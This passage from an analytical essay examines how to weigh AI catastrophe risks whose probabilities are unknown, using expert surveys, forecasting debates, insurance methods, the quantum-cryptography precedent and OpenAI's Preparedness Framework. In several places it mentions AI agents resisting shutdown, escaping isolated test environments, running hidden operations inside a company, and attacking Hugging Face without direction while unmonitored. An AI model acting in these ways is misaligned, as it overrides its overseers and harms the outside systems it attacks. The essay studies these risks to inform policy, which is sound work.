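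Both sides could learn more from the next incident by choosing an event now on which their forecasts differ. Suppose they choose an AI agent that keeps running for a month, by the end of 2027, while its developer tries to shut it down, and they agree that this has a 30% chance if AI is on course for catastrophe and a 2% chance if it isn't. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.02, or 15, and the sceptic's 1% should rise to about 13%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.70 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.71, and the believer's 50% should fall to about 42%.

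## How to weigh threats whose probability nobody knows

Suppose a software company is comparing two threats. Ransomware has a 30% chance each year of costing $2 million. A failure in the company's AI product has a 0.01% chance each year of costing $10 billion, counting other people's losses as well as its own. The expected yearly losses are:

ransomware: 0.30 × $2 million = $600,000

AI failure: 0.0001 × $10 billion = $1 million

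The AI failure ranks first. But if the 0.01% estimate is ten times too high, the expected loss from the AI failure is only $100,000 and ransomware ranks first. The order changes at a probability of 0.006%, or about one chance in 17,000.

The company can check the 30% against what happened to similar firms, but it has nothing to check the 0.01% against. An event with that probability happens about once in 10,000 years, and one a tenth as likely about once in 100,000 years, so ten years without the event would barely help the company choose between the two estimates. Two people who agree about everything else could still rank these threats differently because they estimate this probability differently.

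### What experts estimate

When nobody can measure a probability, the usual substitute is to ask experts for estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the estimates of 272 AI experts from 37 countries. The study used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Its three rounds ran from September to November 2025, before the breach of Hugging Face.

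The experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the five years to 2030. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the average probability of a catastrophe for five of the risks.

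| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had an average of at least 10%. Even with mitigations, none fell below 5%.

These alarming figures are easy to misread. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported a 12% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and "another 12%" from weapons and mass harm. The two figures shouldn't be added, as that wording suggests, because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Axios also left the intangible harms out of the definition of catastrophe, so a reader would take every percentage to mean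 the chance of mass death or huge financial losses.

Even the two measurable thresholds are far apart. American government agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million, which makes a million deaths equivalent to about $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. In a trial of the questionnaire, the researchers found a $10 billion threshold too low because some AI risks already cost more than that every year. An expert who put the chance of false information causing a catastrophe at 12.8% may therefore have been thinking of fraud or the decay of elections. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not match across kinds of harm.

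The choice of experts probably raised the figures too. The researchers invited people from a database they had compiled, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached professional networks and let people nominate themselves through a public form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. People worried about AI are more likely to choose this work, volunteer for such a study and finish it. Each expert also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Specialists in a risk such as bioweapons know more about it than most people, but they may also worry about it more.

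Averages can also hide disagreement. If nine experts say 2% and a tenth says 90%, the average is 10.8%, although nine of the ten think a catastrophe is unlikely. The actual panel disagreed most about the extreme outcomes.

Nor do the separate figures show how likely it is that *some* catastrophe will happen by 2030. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

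1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If all 18 described the same event, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures, which they say summarise beliefs, not tested frequencies. They add that their panellists were specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The study is much better evidence of which risks worry specialists most than of how often those risks will end in catastrophe.

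### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not base decisions on numbers like these. They were writing about extinction, for which there is even less evidence, but most of their reasoning also applies to smaller catastrophes.

To convince a sceptic, a forecaster can count past cases, as a car insurer counts accidents among similar drivers. There are no past cases of extinction by AI, and the proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, reveal little about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. A forecaster can also calculate from a model. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics, so they can estimate the frequency of large impacts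 that nobody has seen. AI risk depends on inventions and politics, for which no such model exists.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of forecasting events such as elections and wars. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid participants for persuading others.

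Forecasters' track records don't settle who is right about the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. When the true probability is one in a million, she forecasts one in a hundred. Such events hardly ever happen, so this has almost no effect on her score. Under one common scoring rule, judges would need about a hundred million forecasts to be confident that the other forecaster was better. Under another, they would need about a trillion.

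Scoring can also encourage high estimates. Under the rule the forecasting site Metaculus uses, a forecaster who says 0% loses infinitely many points if the event happens, while one who says 1% loses very little if it doesn't. Anyone unsure therefore has a reason to choose the higher end of their range.

All this would matter less if people used the numbers only to express worry. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using them to justify restricting people's freedom, for example by banning companies from publishing their models. A government that does this owes the people affected an explanation, which it can't give if it relies on an unexplained guess.

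The essay claims that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. A reader replied beneath it that uncertainty weakens this claim too, and asked how anyone could know it if nobody can estimate the risk. This is a good objection. A footnote in the essay answers part of it by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions.

Price puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that institutions choose which mistakes to avoid. An emergency room admits many people with harmless chest pain so as not to send home one person having a heart attack. A criminal court lets some guilty people go so as not to convict an innocent one. Price thinks AI risk should be treated the way an emergency room treats chest pain, since wrongly dismissing it could lead to eight billion deaths.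 Narayanan and Kapoor treat a restriction on AI more like a conviction. Both comparisons are reasonable, but the emergency room fits better when the measure is paying someone to look for a danger, and the court fits better when it is banning a company's product.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress, published a longer reply called *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes a later essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if further research might show that it is zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. They don't count nuclear war as speculative, because more observation is unlikely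 to settle whether it will happen.

AI Futures Project replies that forecasts of nuclear war are disputed guesses too. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. AI Futures Project concedes that AI is a harder case, but calls this a difference of degree. That seems right, and governments prepare for nuclear war without an agreed probability.

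The same reply compares dismissing speculative risks with the early response to Covid-19. In early March 2020, some commentators thought a global disaster unlikely because most such fears come to nothing. Others expected a pandemic because a contagious virus had already escaped containment in a world full of air travel. Covid is a hand-picked example, as the reply partly admits by mentioning the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing, and people had also seen pandemics before. But the reply identifies a real mistake, which is acting as if a danger were certainly absent because one is very uncertain about it.

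Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. The company at the start of this section can apply the same idea to a control that would halve the chance of the AI failure.

| Chance of the failure each year | Expected saving from the control |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | $500,000 |
| 0.001% | $50,000 |

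Two people whose probability estimates differ tenfold should both buy the control if it costs $20,000 a year, and neither should if it costs $2 million. They need to settle their disagreement about the probability only if the price falls between the savings each would expect from the control.

In May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan gave examples of measures they support. Laboratories that make DNA to order could screen orders better, and governments could help schools, hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software. These measures also help against dangers unrelated to AI. They are cheap compared with controlling who may build or publish advanced models, which Kapoor and Narayanan think would delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only a few months. The approach is weakest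 against a catastrophe so severe that nobody could recover from it, because the measures in dispute there are the expensive ones, and whether they are justified depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Sometimes an expert can calculate a probability and it comes out extremely low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a decision-maker shouldn't simply adopt it. The expert has calculated how likely the catastrophe is *if the argument is sound*. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound. Then:

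P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The total risk is the risk if the argument is sound times the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed times the chance that it is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the reader still thinks catastrophe unlikely, again one in a thousand. The total is:

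(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

That is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Experts have made such mistakes. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo, which they expected to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving a form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the boat's crew.

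Another mistake concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had even a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than two in a billion.

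The collider had been running for five years when the researchers Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the case for its safety. That case relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth. But nobody could have observed anything else, since people exist only on planets that survive. After correcting for this, they estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, which still supported the conclusion that the collider was safe.

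Extremely small probability estimates are the most vulnerable to the criticism that the reasoning behind them may be flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, speaking of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If his reasoning had a one in a million chance of being flawed, and disaster had a one in a billion chance if it was, the real risk would be about 10⁻¹⁵, which is still tiny but 10²⁵ times larger than his figure.

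The formula applies equally to arguments for doom. Suppose somebody argues that advanced AI has a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe. A listener thinks the argument has an even chance of being sound, and puts the risk at 2% if it isn't. The listener's estimate should be:

(0.95 × 0.5) + (0.02 × 0.5) = 0.485

Doubt about the argument has roughly halved the estimated risk. A more sceptical listener, who gives the argument only a 10% chance of being sound, should put the risk at about 11%, which is far below 95% but still high enough to matter. Thinking the argument is probably wrong is therefore not enough to call the risk negligible. To get below one in a thousand, a sceptic would have to give the argument less than about a one in a thousand chance of being right.

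Nobody can look these inputs up. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model cannot be used to estimate the probability that it is itself mistaken, so the estimates are still partly guesses. But rough guesses are often enough to show that a claim of extreme safety is too strong. An AI company might say that an agent has a one in a million chance of escaping its test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI believed its agents were isolated, so it would need a very good reason to put the chance of a mistake in its next argument for isolation below one in a thousand.

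Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent safety arguments. If two such arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Independence is hard to achieve with AI. If a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, for example, the same fault could make both fail.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Multiplying probabilities by losses can lead to trouble when the losses are unlimited. Bostrom illustrated this in 2009 with a story called *Pascal's Mugging*, a name Yudkowsky had coined two years earlier. An unarmed man asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to bring him an enormous reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but he can't say that the chance of the man keeping his promise is exactly zero.

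Suppose that the wallet is worth $100 and Pascal gives the story a one in a trillion chance of being true. If the mugger offers a reward worth a thousand trillion dollars, its expected value is:

10⁻¹² × $10¹⁵ = $1,000

The expected payoff is ten times the value of the wallet, so Pascal should apparently hand it over. If he lowers his estimate of the probability that the mugger will pay, the mugger can promise more.

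Critics of AI doom see the same trick in arguments that count everyone who might ever live. If extinction would rule out trillions of trillions of future lives, even a tiny chance of preventing it seems to outweigh every other cause. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning with Pascal's own wager, which says people should believe in God because the reward might be infinite.

In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton proposed treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He argued that people who always maximise expected value can needlessly end up poor and close to death, because they keep giving up real goods for tiny chances of fantastic ones. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon had already suggested ignoring anything less likely than one in 10,000, roughly a healthy middle-aged man's chance of dying on a given day.

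Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson objected in 2020 to ignoring risks below a probability threshold. If a factory is about to release a gas that will certainly kill one person in a town of a million, and nobody knows whom, each resident has a one in a million chance of being killed. A planner who looks at the residents one by one and ignores any risk below one in 10,000 will ignore the risk to every resident, even though one of them is certain to die. The planner could avoid this by combining the outcomes into "someone dies". But then he needs to know which outcomes to combine before he can ignore any of them, and ordinary people lack the information and time to do that for every choice.

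The superforecasters' median estimate for AI, 0.38% by 2100, is well above Buffon's threshold. Spread evenly over the 78 years between the tournament and 2100, it is about 0.005% a year, or one in 20,000, which is below the threshold. A government that applied the threshold to one year at a time could ignore the danger every year for the rest of the century.

Price accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable worry in general, but says it isn't relevant to AI because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. Published estimates support this. The Delphi panel's figures ranged from 5% to more than 20%, and even the superforecasters' median is billions of times higher than the chance Pascal gave the mugger. Narayanan and Kapoor report that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They reply that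 this is about a thousand times too high for an optimist. That implies an optimist's figure would be about 0.015%, or one in 7,000, which is still higher than some risks people wear seat belts to guard against.

A critic can correctly object that Price relies on estimates whose reliability is in dispute. But a critic who thinks the estimates are meaningless can't use them to show that the probability is tiny either. To justify the comparison with the mugger, the critic needs a separate reason to believe that catastrophe is almost impossible.

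The problem can also arise when a catastrophe is fairly likely but one person's chance of preventing it is minute. A donor who believes there is a 10% risk might be able to reduce it by only one part in a billion. If the donor justifies the gift by multiplying that reduction by all the people who could ever live, the reasoning looks much like Pascal's. A government choosing rules for the whole industry is in a different position because it could plausibly change the risk noticeably.

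### Two tests that need no number

For some dangers, nobody can defend even a rough probability. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests testing claims that something *might* happen by asking whether an equally good story supports the opposite conclusion. If one does, the two cancel out and neither is a reason to act.

Ord and colleagues use similar reasoning against the charge that their formula would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but nothing connects pencils with the end of the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so. Pascal could give the mugger the same reply, because a stranger who rewards people for refusing to be robbed is no harder to imagine.

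Testing claims about AI against an opposite story gives mixed results. One claim is that a capable system would tend to resist being switched off because it can't finish its task once it is off. In the opposite story, the system seeks to be switched off because that helps it finish. This might be true of a few unusual tasks but not of most, so the first story is stronger and the claim survives. Another claim is that governments should halt AI research because it might lead to catastrophe. Someone can reply that without AI the world might fail to stop a terrible pandemic. This opposite story is plausible enough that people would have to compare the evidence for each.

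Hansson's test is therefore good for ruling out fantasies, but it can't settle a dispute in which both sides have evidence. It also requires judging which story is better supported. This is a kind of comparison of likelihoods, though it is easier than estimating either probability.

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended the *precautionary principle*, the idea that people should sometimes act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. Drawing on John Rawls, he argued that it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad when three conditions hold: the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could turn out unacceptably badly. He added that the outcomes they consider must be *realistic*, so that they don't base the decision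 on a far-fetched scenario just because its outcome is the worst.

The literal paperclip maximiser fails this requirement. An AI agent that damages many hospitals' computers at once meets it easily, because agents have broken into outside systems and faulty software has disrupted hospitals around the world. A permanent takeover by AI is harder to classify. Cotra imagines agents running a hidden operation inside an AI company. This is more realistic than a robot army, but reasonable people disagree about whether a company would overlook it for several generations of models.

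Calling a threat "realistic" is partly a way of saying that its probability is above some threshold. But people can investigate whether a threat is realistic, for example by asking whether each step resembles something that has happened and what would have to change for it to happen again.

The condition about gains is probably the bigger obstacle to using Gardiner's principle on AI. Many people expect AI to cure diseases and make the world much richer, and they care a lot about these benefits. For them, the condition fails if the cautious option is to stop all AI development. It may hold for a narrower precaution, such as testing dangerous models only on isolated machines, because that would give up very little of the benefit.

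### Writing the scenario, then pricing it

These methods all assume that somebody has already thought of the danger. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that identifying the dangers is a large part of the difficulty with advanced AI. Regulators who assess a new medicine may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like. Nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong with AI, and people tend to assume that the worst thing they have seen is the worst that can happen.

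Their model for doing better comes from terrorism insurance. A US government programme requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one exercise, a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning. It contains 100 pounds of TNT and a stated amount of radioactive caesium, which a light wind carries northeast across the city. Each insurer works out what it would owe for damaged buildings, interrupted business and injured workers. The scenario is as specific as any movie plot, but insurers use it to estimate their exposure, not to argue for guarding that street corner.

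Carpenter and colleagues want to do something similar for AI, in three steps that people would repeat regularly. In the first, a team writes detailed stories of catastrophes. One story might be about an AI agent that maintains a payroll company's software, deletes the main records during a routine repair, and sends a faulty update to thousands of employers. To make the story useful, the team explains what causes each event and what could have stopped it. In this example, they would include whether the backups were on the same network and how long employers could pay people by other means.

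In the second step, insurance underwriters, the people who decide what an insurer should charge for a risk, estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. Carpenter and colleagues begin with a standard formula from insurance:

total loss over a period = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

N is the number of events in the period, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Both are uncertain, so the total loss has a range of possible values, some much more likely than others. If the underwriters expect the payroll disaster once in 50 years, at an average cost of $3 billion, its expected yearly loss is $60 million.

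In the third step, decision-makers combine the results for many stories into a few figures, such as the average yearly loss and the chance of losing more than $100 billion. Then the process starts again. If the underwriters couldn't price the payroll story without knowing how many employers share one supplier, for example, the writers find out and revise it. Each round produces prices for some events that nobody had imagined before.

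Carpenter and colleagues say that the storytellers and the underwriters should work independently. This is sensible because a vivid story can seem more probable than it is, as experiments on the conjunction fallacy showed, and its author is the person most likely to believe it. They also recommend examining several kinds of risk in parallel. In their mathematical model, the process gives better estimates than relying on past events alone, under assumptions about costs that they consider reasonable. They also expect it to limit excessive fear, since a story is less frightening if an underwriter can find no plausible way for it to happen.

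Tests of AI threats need repeating because AI changes quickly. In a 2024 RAND study, teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to how workable their plans were. The study tested the models of the time. A team with a 2026 model might do no better, but somebody would have to run the exercise again to know.

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint still applies to the second step. An underwriter estimating how often AI agents will cause a new kind of disaster has no past cases to count, and may just produce another guess. The terrorism exercise doesn't solve this problem, because the request to insurers that Carpenter and colleagues quote covers only how much they would lose if the bomb went off, not how likely that is.

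Underwriters have better evidence for the size of a loss than for its probability, because they can look up how many employers use the payroll company and what a missed payday costs. An estimate of the loss is useful even when the probability is unknown. If keeping the payroll backups on a separate network would cost $3 million a year and prevent the $3 billion loss, it is worth buying as long as the disaster has more than a one in a thousand chance of happening each year. People may still disagree about whether the chance is that high, but the payroll company's engineers can look for evidence by giving an agent the same repair on a copy of the system a thousand times and counting how often it deletes the records.

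## Criteria for preparing against a threat that has not happened

Several governments have told banks, hospitals and ministries to replace much of their encryption to guard against attacks by quantum computers. Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough for such an attack, but one could break the codes that protect most payments, medical records and diplomatic messages. This is the clearest precedent for preparing against a threat that has not happened, so it is a useful standard for judging the case for preparing against an AI catastrophe.

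### The quantum precedent

When someone opens a private connection over the internet, the two computers agree on a secret key using a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method that would let a quantum computer reverse it. Today's quantum computers are much too small and error-prone to use his method on real keys. But a spy agency can record encrypted traffic now and keep it until a better machine exists, so some of today's secrets may already be held by people who will one day be able to read them.

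The cryptographer Michele Mosca reduced the timing problem to an inequality, which *Getting Started With Quantum Security & PQC* explains. An organisation should already have started replacing its encryption if:

X + Y > Z

X is the number of years its data must stay secret, Y is the number of years the replacement will take, and Z is the number of years until somebody has the machine.

Suppose a hospital group has to keep records secret for 10 years, needs 7 years to replace its encryption, and expects a machine that can break its current encryption to arrive in 12 years. The secrecy and replacement periods add up to 17 years, which is more than 12. A record sent under the old encryption in year 2 must stay secret until year 12, so it is just about safe. Records sent that way between year 2 and year 7, when the replacement is complete, will become readable while they are still sensitive.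 To protect those five years of patients' records, the group would have had to start replacing its encryption five years ago.

Nobody knows Z, of course. Mosca himself puts the chance of such a machine at 10% within five years and about 30% within ten, according to The International Risk Podcast's *Not If, But When*. A survey of 26 experts that he and a colleague published in March 2026 gave averages of 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within fifteen. (Those figures come from Arqit's *Two Clocks*, and Arqit sells protection against quantum computers.)

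An organisation can plan without knowing the date by estimating how likely the machine is to arrive within X + Y years. For the hospital group, that period is 17 years, and the chance is better than even on the survey's figures. For a shop whose order records matter for one year and which could switch in four, the period is five years, and Mosca puts the chance at 10%. The shop can reasonably wait for its software suppliers to make the change, even though it accepts the same forecast as the hospital group.

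Official deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography mostly fall between 2030 and 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to identify by 2028 what they need to replace, do the most important work by 2031 and finish by 2035 (The Quantum Insider, *UK Sets Timeline, Road Map for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*, 2025). Its guidance is mainly for large organisations and operators of critical infrastructure (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Sets 2035 Deadline for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*). American guidance deprecates the vulnerable methods by 2030 and disallows them by 2035 (The Quantum Insider, *Quantum Security Deadlines are Here*). New equipment for US national security systems must be quantum-resistant from 2027 (Mondaq, *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Australia's deadline for finishing is 2030 (GSMA, *Post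 Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*).

Some specialists think 2035 is too late. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda assumes that everything may have to be ready by 2029. He would treat any connection that still uses the old method of key exchange as potentially compromised, because it is very hard to be sure that every secret sent over it will stop mattering within three years.

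Preparing for an AI catastrophe, like preparing for the quantum threat, could take longer than people have. The quantum case is more persuasive because its mechanism is known and its remedy is specified. Mathematicians have checked Shor's algorithm for three decades, and engineers can measure progress towards the machine needed to run it. Nobody has an equally exact account of how an AI system would take lasting power. In August 2024 the American standards agency, NIST, published replacement methods of encryption, so an engineer knows what to install and an auditor can check whether it is there. Nobody can describe what a finished defence against AI takeover would look like, so nobody can estimate with any confidence how long it would take to prepare.

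The quantum case shows that sober institutions will spend money on a threat that has been argued for but has not happened, when they can follow the argument and know what to buy. It doesn't show that they were right to prepare early, because the quantum computer may take fifty years to arrive, in which case much of the hurry will have been unnecessary.

### How institutions draw the line

Most institutions that plan for disasters have a rule for which ones to leave out. The British government publishes a National Risk Register, a public version of a classified assessment. For each risk, officials describe a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst form the risk could plausibly take, excluding highly unlikely variations. They then estimate how bad the scenario would be and how likely it is to happen within two years for malicious attacks, or five years for most other risks. A fire service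 or hospital can plan for the scenario without expecting it to happen.

How well a country prepares depends heavily on which variations of a threat officials set aside. The 2017 register allowed for an influenza pandemic that killed between 20,000 and 750,000 people in Britain. Its scenario for a new infectious disease other than flu had several thousand people falling ill and up to 100 dying. Covid-19 belonged to this second category and killed more than 200,000. That toll was within the range officials had considered for flu, and the official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

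A planner could easily do the same with AI, for example by preparing thoroughly for a hostile government that uses AI against hospitals while assuming that AI agents acting without orders will never do worse than delete a database. The short time limits also wrongly exclude a danger that is ten years away but takes eight years to prepare for. Britain treats AI partly as a *chronic risk*, one that builds up slowly, and assesses such risks separately, without the time limit. This helps only if someone then gets the money and authority to act on the assessment.

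The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a *design basis threat*, the attack that a nuclear power station's own guards must be able to defeat. The published rules describe a well-trained armed group that might have vehicle bombs, help from an employee and the ability to attack computers. The exact number of attackers and their weapons are secret. Mock attackers test the guards at least every three years, and an operator can pass or fail, whereas no operator could pass a test against the unbeatable enemy in Mickens's column.

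The commission also limits which attackers the guards must be able to defeat. A rule from the 1960s excuses operators from defending against an enemy of the United States, because that is a job for the armed forces. In 2007 the commission declined to add an attack by a hijacked airliner to the design basis threat, because it held that the federal government was responsible for stopping one. Six years after September 11, it clearly considered such an attack possible, and in 2009 it required the designers of new reactors to work out what an impact would do.

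This is a good model for an AI laboratory, which might state that its controls should stop a criminal gang and its own agents but probably not the full effort of a foreign intelligence service. The danger is that the state never takes responsibility for the threats left to it. A company may also press for its threat model to assume a weaker attacker. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the commission's staff had removed some weapons from a draft after the nuclear industry objected to them. An AI laboratory that writes its own threat model has more freedom than any nuclear operator, because it both chooses the attacker and judges whether its defences are adequate.

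### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria that a dangerous ability must meet before the company tracks it in its models. Each criterion is sensible but could exclude an ability that should be tracked.

| Test | What it requires | What it might wrongly exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Somebody can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm | A disaster that comes from many small failures interacting |
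| Measurable | OpenAI has, or can build, tests that closely track the potential for harm | A danger nobody yet knows how to test |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Smaller harms that happen in a great many places |
| Net new | Nobody could do the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021 | An old danger that AI makes somewhat more common |
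| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to repair it | Slow damage that people could repair but don't |

Three kinds of ability met OpenAI's criteria: those that help people make biological or chemical weapons, those that help with cyberattacks, and those that speed up AI research itself. OpenAI put several others in a second group for further study. Nuclear weapons are there partly because nobody can properly study their development without access to classified information, a reason unrelated to how much damage the weapons would do. A model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown is in the second group because OpenAI thought its account of the danger was not yet mature enough.

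OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework altogether. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer regarded mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and often needed remedies from society as a whole. It kept separate rules against using its products to manipulate political views. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, includes harmful manipulation as one of its four risks, which Chin lists. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and Europe. Its contents page lists harmful manipulation and loss of control.

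In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the five tests cover only specific, named, measurable things that might go wrong. Schneier has similarly criticized officials for defending against particular plots, but that criticism applies much less to OpenAI's categories, which are broad abilities.

The attack on Hugging Face is a fair trial of these criteria. In April 2025, OpenAI's framework listed "long-range autonomy", which includes carrying out a cyberattack without human direction, among the abilities for further study. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents attacked another company without anyone directing them. OpenAI had also warned, in the framework's discussion of cybersecurity, that a model with this sort of autonomy might get past isolation and monitoring, and so undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. OpenAI had therefore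 described the right causal path, but it still ran the July tests without the monitoring system that would probably have caught the agents.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing document. No new version seems to have appeared by early December, so the five tests apparently still stand. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, its highest level of danger, but on 1 September 2026 it announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model Astra had reached that level for cybersecurity.

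OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes that AI companies agree on a series of capability thresholds, and that permission to pass the first should depend mainly on how well people can monitor the models. A monitoring test would relate more closely to what went wrong in July than the five tests do, because it would concern what a model's owners could see rather than what the model could do.

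### Seven criteria

The rules above have different gaps, so a planner can do better by combining them. *Converging Risks* (2026), by the think tank Federation of American Scientists, adds two questions that the other rules mostly lack. The paper, which the Future of Life Institute funded, advises policymakers to ask what evidence would support or challenge a claimed risk, and whether that evidence is likely to arrive while they can still change course.

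| Criterion | Question to ask | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Causal path | Can somebody list the steps and grade the evidence for each? | OpenAI's first test; Chin's pathways |
| Early sign | What would people see before the harm, and who is looking? | OpenAI's second test |
| Irreversibility | If it happened once, could people recover and try again? | OpenAI's fifth test; the EU code |
| Lead time | Would preparing take longer than the likely warning? | Mosca's inequality |
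| Value anyway | Would the measure be worth its price if the threat never came? | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Responsible party | Who has the power to act? | The design basis threat |
| Removal | What finding would take the threat off the list? | Federation of American Scientists |

A threat with no causal path is a mere possibility, and a planner can leave it out. Hansson's test of the opposite story and Gardiner's demand for realistic outcomes remove much the same threats. If there is a path, the planner should draw it. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommend several diagrams that other dangerous industries use, including the *bow tie*. The event, such as "an agent leaves its test environment", goes in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Existing controls are marked on the lines between them, so any line without a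 control is easy to see. Koessler and Schuett say that such techniques are not enough for catastrophic risks from AI, but that companies have no excuse for skipping them.

The early sign needs more care than OpenAI's second test gives it. If OpenAI can't measure an ability, it puts the ability aside for study. But a credible disaster that would arrive without any sign is a reason to prepare sooner, because waiting for a sign would mean waiting for the disaster. A planner can therefore put a threat on a watch list only if there is something to watch, and if the following does *not* hold:

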